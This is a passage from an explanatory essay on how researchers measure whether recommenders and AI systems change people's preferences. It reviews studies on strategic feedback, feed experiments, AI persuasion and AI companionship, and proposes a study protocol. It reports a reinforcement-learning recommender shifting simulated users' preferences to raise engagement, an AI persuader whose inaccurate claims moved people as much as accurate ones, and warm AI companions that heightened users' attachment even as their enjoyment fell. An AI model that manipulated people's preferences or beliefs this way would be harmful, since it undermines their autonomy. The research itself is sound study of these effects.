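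An observer can partly correct for this if the log also records what was on the screen when each song was picked. But he would still assume that people pick songs because they want to hear them. Someone who knows the service learns from her clicks may instead pick a song to influence what it plays next.

### Clicking to steer the recommendations

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave differently when they think an algorithm is learning their tastes. They built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs. They told a random half of participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was about what music people like in general. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657.

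Everyone first listened for five minutes as they would on an ordinary service. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and the rest nothing new. The player chose songs at random in both sessions, so nothing people did affected what they heard.

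People who thought likes mattered gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average, while people who thought listening time mattered gave 6.4. The researchers had formed the groups at random, so the groups should have had the same tastes on average. Compared with people who didn't expect recommendations, those who did gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent about 18% less time on each song. An observer who saw only the logs might have thought the people expecting recommendations had stronger opinions about music.

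Some participants may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who expected recommendations also used the pause, back and fast-forward controls more, though nobody had mentioned those controls. And people who were told that listening time mattered gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than people who were told nothing new, although their instructions didn't mention likes. These are good replies, but one result doesn't fit well with the researchers' explanation. If people were steering the algorithm for their own benefit, their beliefs about it should have affected their behavior more when they expected recommendations, and the study found no strong evidence of this. Some of those who expected no recommendations may have been trying to help the researchers learn, or clicking out of habit from using services that do learn from them.

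The experiment counted likes and dislikes together, so it shows only that people give more or less feedback depending on what they believe about the algorithm. The evidence that they misreport which songs they like comes from a survey afterwards. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar music. Others said they avoid giving a thumbs-up to songs they enjoy, so that the service won't play too many of the same kind. About 47% of answers described behaviour like this on real services. That figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results varied a lot.

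### Estimating changes from logs

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. The method uses records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose.

The method needs a rule that connects preferences to choices. In their simulations, the chance that a user picks an item is proportional to

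(the item's share of what is on the screen) × exp(β × its value to the user),

which is the logit model described earlier, with β as the scale factor and an allowance for what is on the screen. This handles the listener who picks at random. If half the screen is metal and she plays metal half the time, the rule implies that she values metal and folk equally. If only 30% of the screen is metal and she still plays metal half the time, then with β at 1 she values metal more by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

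Carroll and colleagues then train a neural network on many people's records. The network uses each person's record to assign probabilities to what she might currently prefer, and training adjusts it until these probabilities, combined with the choice rule, predict her next choice well. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it choose the next screen. They then draw a simulated choice, add it to her record and repeat the process. Many such runs show how her preferences would probably develop.

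The method was tested on simulated users, whose true preferences were known, with 10,000 records of ten choices each. The simulated users drifted towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, given what they expected the recommender to show them. One recommender optimised for immediate engagement, while another used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to optimise for engagement over the whole period.

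| Recommender | Total engagement, by users' preferences at the time | Value of the same items, by users' starting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Pursues long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Pursues long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender scored highest when judged by the preferences it had produced and lowest when judged by users' starting preferences. The penalty kept it closer to users' starting preferences and to those they would have developed if a recommender had shown them random items. The penalised recommender still ranked above the unpenalised one overall when the researchers used the network's estimates instead of the true preferences. But the network's estimate of the −0.08 in the table was 1.28, so it underestimated how far users' preferences had moved.

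Carroll and colleagues never tested the method on people. They also set up the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain by shifting preferences, which may not be true of every real service. The method also assumes a rule for how people choose, and the participant who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated would break it. Carroll and colleagues found that the network predicted choices less well when they gave it a wrong rule, and they suggest using this as a warning sign. But this check can miss a wrong rule, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such a rule can predict someone's choices perfectly if it is combined with the wrong preferences.

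### Experiments that change people's feeds

Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by randomly assigning people to feeds. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Nearly 5,000 people took part. According to Bocconi University, the study was independent of X and the researchers paid the participants.

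The researchers measured engagement on X and surveyed people's political attitudes before and after the seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased people's engagement and moved their opinions to the right. They became more likely to prioritize Republican policy issues, to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and to hold pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine, according to the University of St.Gallen. The shifts in opinion were small, between about 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations, an author told PsyPost (2026).

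The change in priorities comes closest to a change in comparative preference, because giving one issue priority means ranking it above others. But someone may rank crime higher because her feed has convinced her that crime is rising, even though her concern for safety hasn't changed. Opinions about Ukraine and the Trump investigations depend more obviously on what people believe has happened. So the experiment shows that the feed changed people's political attitudes, but not whether it changed what they fundamentally want.

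Switching people from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. A later paper on simulating such experiments, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), summarises the likely reason, which is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists and they kept following them after they switched. Their chronological feeds would still have contained those activists' posts. The algorithm's effect may have lasted because people's attitudes had settled, or because they kept seeing the posts that had changed their attitudes.

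The comparison is also weakened because people had chosen their original feeds themselves, although the researchers decided at random who would switch. Those who had already picked the algorithm might have responded differently to any change. Still, the result suggests that experiments that only take a feed away may miss its earlier effects. A series of studies with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had found that replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed did not affect political attitudes. If people keep what they picked up from an algorithm, the algorithm could have changed their attitudes before the studies began.

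The longest of these field experiments ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to test alternative rankings of Facebook, X and Reddit feeds with 9,386 Americans. A control group got each platform's ordinary ranking. The others got one of five alternatives, which made changes such as moving constructive posts up the feed or adding news from reliable sources.

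Stray and colleagues found that, across all five alternatives, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent 0.32 minutes more a day on X, but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy with the other side.

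The warmth scale is closer to a measure of liking than to a choice between the parties, because people rate each one separately. A reader might warm to the other party because a post corrected a mistaken belief about its voters, in which case the change in feeling comes from a change in belief. Time on X is also poor evidence of what people want, since the experiment changed what X offered them. Neither this study nor the one on X relied on choices from a fixed set of options for its main results.

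The final survey took place in January 2025, while the extension was still altering people's feeds. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect they measured would continue for as long as the new ranking did. They may be right, but the survey doesn't show whether people would stay warmer towards the other party after going back to an ordinary feed.

An experiment can also underestimate a feed's effect because users affect one another. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people reshared after an algorithm showed them those posts. The algorithm can therefore still influence someone in the chronological group through their friends.

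### Persuasion by conversational AI

An AI assistant can respond directly to a person's reasons for disagreeing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four randomised experiments. They released the work in June 2026 and added a follow-up survey in September. In three of the experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation in which an AI system or a person tried to persuade them. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

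The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people chose to give to Save the Children. Before choosing, they chatted for about ten minutes with either the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, who tried to persuade them to donate. The next table shows the effects compared with the control group.

| | Soon after the conversation | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI, agreement with a policy | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
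| Human persuaders, agreement with a policy | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not detectable) |
| AI, share of the £1 donated | 21.3 points | not detectable |
| Canvassers, share of the £1 donated | 6.6 points | not detectable |

The follow-up came five to ten months later for attitudes and about four and a half months later for donations. The agreement figures cover only conversations whose participants answered the follow-up.

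Beliefs probably account for much of the effect on policy attitudes. The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade by giving information, and the systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages as short and slow as a human debater's, it made about 12 claims and its effect fell by 4.2 points. The number of claims also predicted very well how far people's attitudes moved across the groups of persuaders. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Someone who comes to support a policy because she now thinks it will shorten hospital queues has a new derived preference, but she may have wanted shorter queues all along.

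People might also have reported more agreement because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain this way. That is a good reason to think the remaining 1.9 points are real, but it is little evidence of whether the 11 points that disappeared were compliance or real changes of mind that wore off as people forgot the arguments.

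The donations are better evidence in one respect, because people gave up real money. But a person may donate because she has just been asked and has agreed, without caring any more about the charity than before. This explanation fits the finding that people who had talked to the AI system were especially likely to say that their partner had got them to make concrete plans and build on small commitments. The AI system was also told to explain what a donation achieves, so a change in people's beliefs is another plausible explanation.

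The follow-up on donations resembles a fixed-menu test. People received a new £1 and again chose how much to give to the same charity. They hadn't made that choice before the conversation, but the control group shows roughly what they would have done without being persuaded. At follow-up, the AI group gave only 1.4 points more than the canvassers' group, a difference that could be chance (95% interval −2.2 to 5.0). So there is no sign that the AI system gave people a lasting preference for donating, though a small one could have gone undetected, and some people may have given less because they felt they had already done their share.

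### Four weeks with an AI companion

A single conversation can't show whether people come to want an AI assistant more as they keep using it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They measured liking and wanting separately.

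As a measure of liking, people rated the model after each conversation on how engaging and likeable it was. In the first session, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. The warmer versions raised this "separation distress" by about 6 points on average. Distress rose over the four weeks for everyone, but more steeply with warmer versions, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the model. At the end of the month, people who had used warmer versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their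 answers at the start. So people's enjoyment of the warm versions declined while at least some signs of wanting them increased.

People can be sad that something is ending without really wanting it. A stricter test would let people decide whether to come back, but in this trial they had to talk to the model every weekday. They could choose to stay at the end to say goodbye, which took extra time, and 44% did, possibly out of politeness. People were more likely to say goodbye after a month in this trial than after a single conversation in a separate study, but the researchers did not randomly assign them to the two studies. Within the trial, the warmer versions as a group did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

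Kirk and colleagues sorted people into four categories by whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen, and found that 23% wanted the model more while liking it less. Some of these people were probably in this category by chance, since even someone whose feelings never changed would have to go into one of the four. Comparing warmer and colder versions of the model is more useful, because chance should affect both groups about equally. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more wanted the model more while liking it less.

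The trial also found changes in belief. People who used the warmer versions saw the model as more like a friend and less like a tool, and became somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. Someone who has always wanted company may look for it from an AI system once she believes the system can provide it. Her desire for AI companionship would have grown, but it would depend on a new belief. Participants didn't have to choose between an evening with the model and an evening with a friend, so the trial doesn't show whether the model had moved above any other option in their preferences.

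These results show that wanting can grow over four weeks of use, but not what happens after people have spent a month without the model.

### A protocol that combines the tests

Suppose the music service wants to know whether its personalised feed gives people a taste for metal. In March it recruits 2,000 new subscribers, because people who have used the feed for years may already have changed. It gives a random half the personalised feed, and the others a feed of songs chosen at random. In March and September it measures how often people pick metal in three ways:

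- in the app, where the feed determines what they see
- from a fixed menu, with the same songs on the same terms both times
- from the same menu, after telling people truthfully that their picks are private and won't affect their feed

| Group and measure | March | September | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised feed, in the app | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Personalised feed, fixed menu | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
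| Personalised feed, fixed menu, picks don't steer the feed | 30% | 38% | 8 points |
| Random feed, fixed menu, picks don't steer the feed | 30% | 33% | 3 points |

An observer with only the logs would see a rise of 20 points. The rise is 12 points on a fixed menu, so about 8 of the 20 probably reflect what the app was offering. It is 8 points when people know that their picks won't steer the feed, so another 4 seem to have come from people who picked metal to influence their recommendations. People with the random feed also moved 3 points towards metal, perhaps because a popular metal album came out in the summer. The estimated effect of the personalised feed on people's picks is therefore 8 − 3 = 5 points.

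The comparison works only if both groups choose under the same conditions. Subtracting the control group's 3 points from the 20 in the app would give 17, most of which has nothing to do with taste. People also have to believe the promise that their picks won't affect their feed. Even if they do, someone used to steering her feed may keep doing it out of habit, while someone with a random feed has less reason to form that habit, so some of the 5 points could still come from steering.

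The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. If the change in metal's share has a standard deviation of 25 points across people, then with 1,000 people in each group the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 2.8 to 7.2 points. With 100 in each group it runs from about −1.9 to 11.9, so the service couldn't rule out that the feed had no effect.

Even if the 5-point gap between the groups is real, it may come from a change in beliefs. People may have learned from the feed which metal bands are good, and so recognise the better songs on the menu. The service can reduce this difference in knowledge by playing everyone part of each song before they pick, in both March and September. If the gap then falls from 5 points to 1, new information about the songs probably explains most of the original gap. But the samples won't remove the effect of every belief, such as a belief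 that metal fans are more interesting people.

A passing state could also explain the gap, since someone who has heard metal every day for a week may have a riff stuck in her head or want something loud. To test this, the service moves everyone to the random feed in September and offers the private menu again in December. If the gap is still 5 points, a mood that lasts a few days is no longer a good explanation. If it has shrunk to 2, most of the effect depended on recent exposure, though a preference that fades can still have been real.

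The service should also check what people keep from the feed after it ends. Those who built metal playlists over the summer can go on hearing metal in the autumn, much as users of X went on seeing the activists they had followed. The service could hide the old playlists during the follow-up, with people's agreement, or at least record how often people play them. Even a gap that lasts until December could come from beliefs rather than changed preferences, since people still remember which bands they like after the feed ends.

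The personalised feed may also have affected the control group, even though that group got the random feed. If people with the personalised feed send metal songs to friends in the control group, some of the control group's 3 points could come from the personalised feed, and the estimated effect of 5 points would be too low. Assigning whole groups of friends to the same feed would reduce this problem, but the service would need more people to get an equally precise estimate.

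### Consent, dropouts and control of the data

People who agree to use a music service may not have agreed to let it change their taste. In Franklin and colleagues' terms, they may have preferences about how their preferences form. But telling them the study is about metal music could lead them to pick more of it or avoid it. The service could instead tell everyone beforehand that it will alter some people's feeds and that this may affect what they like, then explain the details at the end. Studies of AI and feeds have made similar compromises. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent but didn't tell people whether they were chatting with a person or an AI system. Participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment didn't know which ranking they had.

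Asking for consent also affects who takes part. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who would not sign up for such conversations may respond differently to persuasion. A music study could have the same problem if people who care deeply about what they listen to refuse to hand over their feed for six months.

Dropout is a more serious problem, because the feed itself may drive people away. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people with the random feed come back in September, but only 800 of the 1,000 with the personalised feed. The 100 extra dropouts may be folk fans who left because they kept getting metal, and the 8-point rise was measured only among the people who stayed.

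The observer can calculate how much these dropouts could matter. If those 100 people had picked metal 30% of the time in March, their share could have fallen by at most 30 points. Including them at that extreme gives an average rise of (800 × 8 − 100 × 30) / 900, or about 3.8 points, against 3 in the control group. The effect would then be about 0.8 points instead of 5, assuming that the 100 people missing from each group for other reasons would have changed by similar amounts. So dropouts alone could account for most of the effect, but not all of it.

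Long studies can lose many more people than this. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, 17,095 people installed the extension, the researchers analysed 9,386, and the final survey received 3,739 responses. Dropout rates did not differ between groups, and those who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed. This is reassuring about the characteristics the researchers measured, but people who share those characteristics can still react differently to a feed. In two of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, fewer people dropped out of the AI and control groups than out of the groups with human persuaders. The researchers calculated worst-case bounds like the one above, and AI's advantage remained positive.

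Which of these checks are possible depends on who holds the data. Platforms have the full record of what they showed people, and outside researchers usually don't. Stray and colleagues got round this by using their extension to record 196 million items that people saw, but it couldn't record or alter what those people saw in the platforms' phone apps. Conversations with AI systems are harder to share because they often contain personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues published their measurements from the conversations, but only 24 example transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, doesn't allow transcripts to be shared with third parties, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive systems.

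In the music study, an independent group should run the fixed menus and keep people's answers. If the service held the answers, it could use them to improve its recommendations, and people would have good reason to doubt the promise that their picks won't affect their feed. The service would still have to give the group its records of what each person saw and played, and the list of who got which feed. Without those, nobody outside the company could check whether the random feed was random, or whether people had been hearing metal all summer through their friends.
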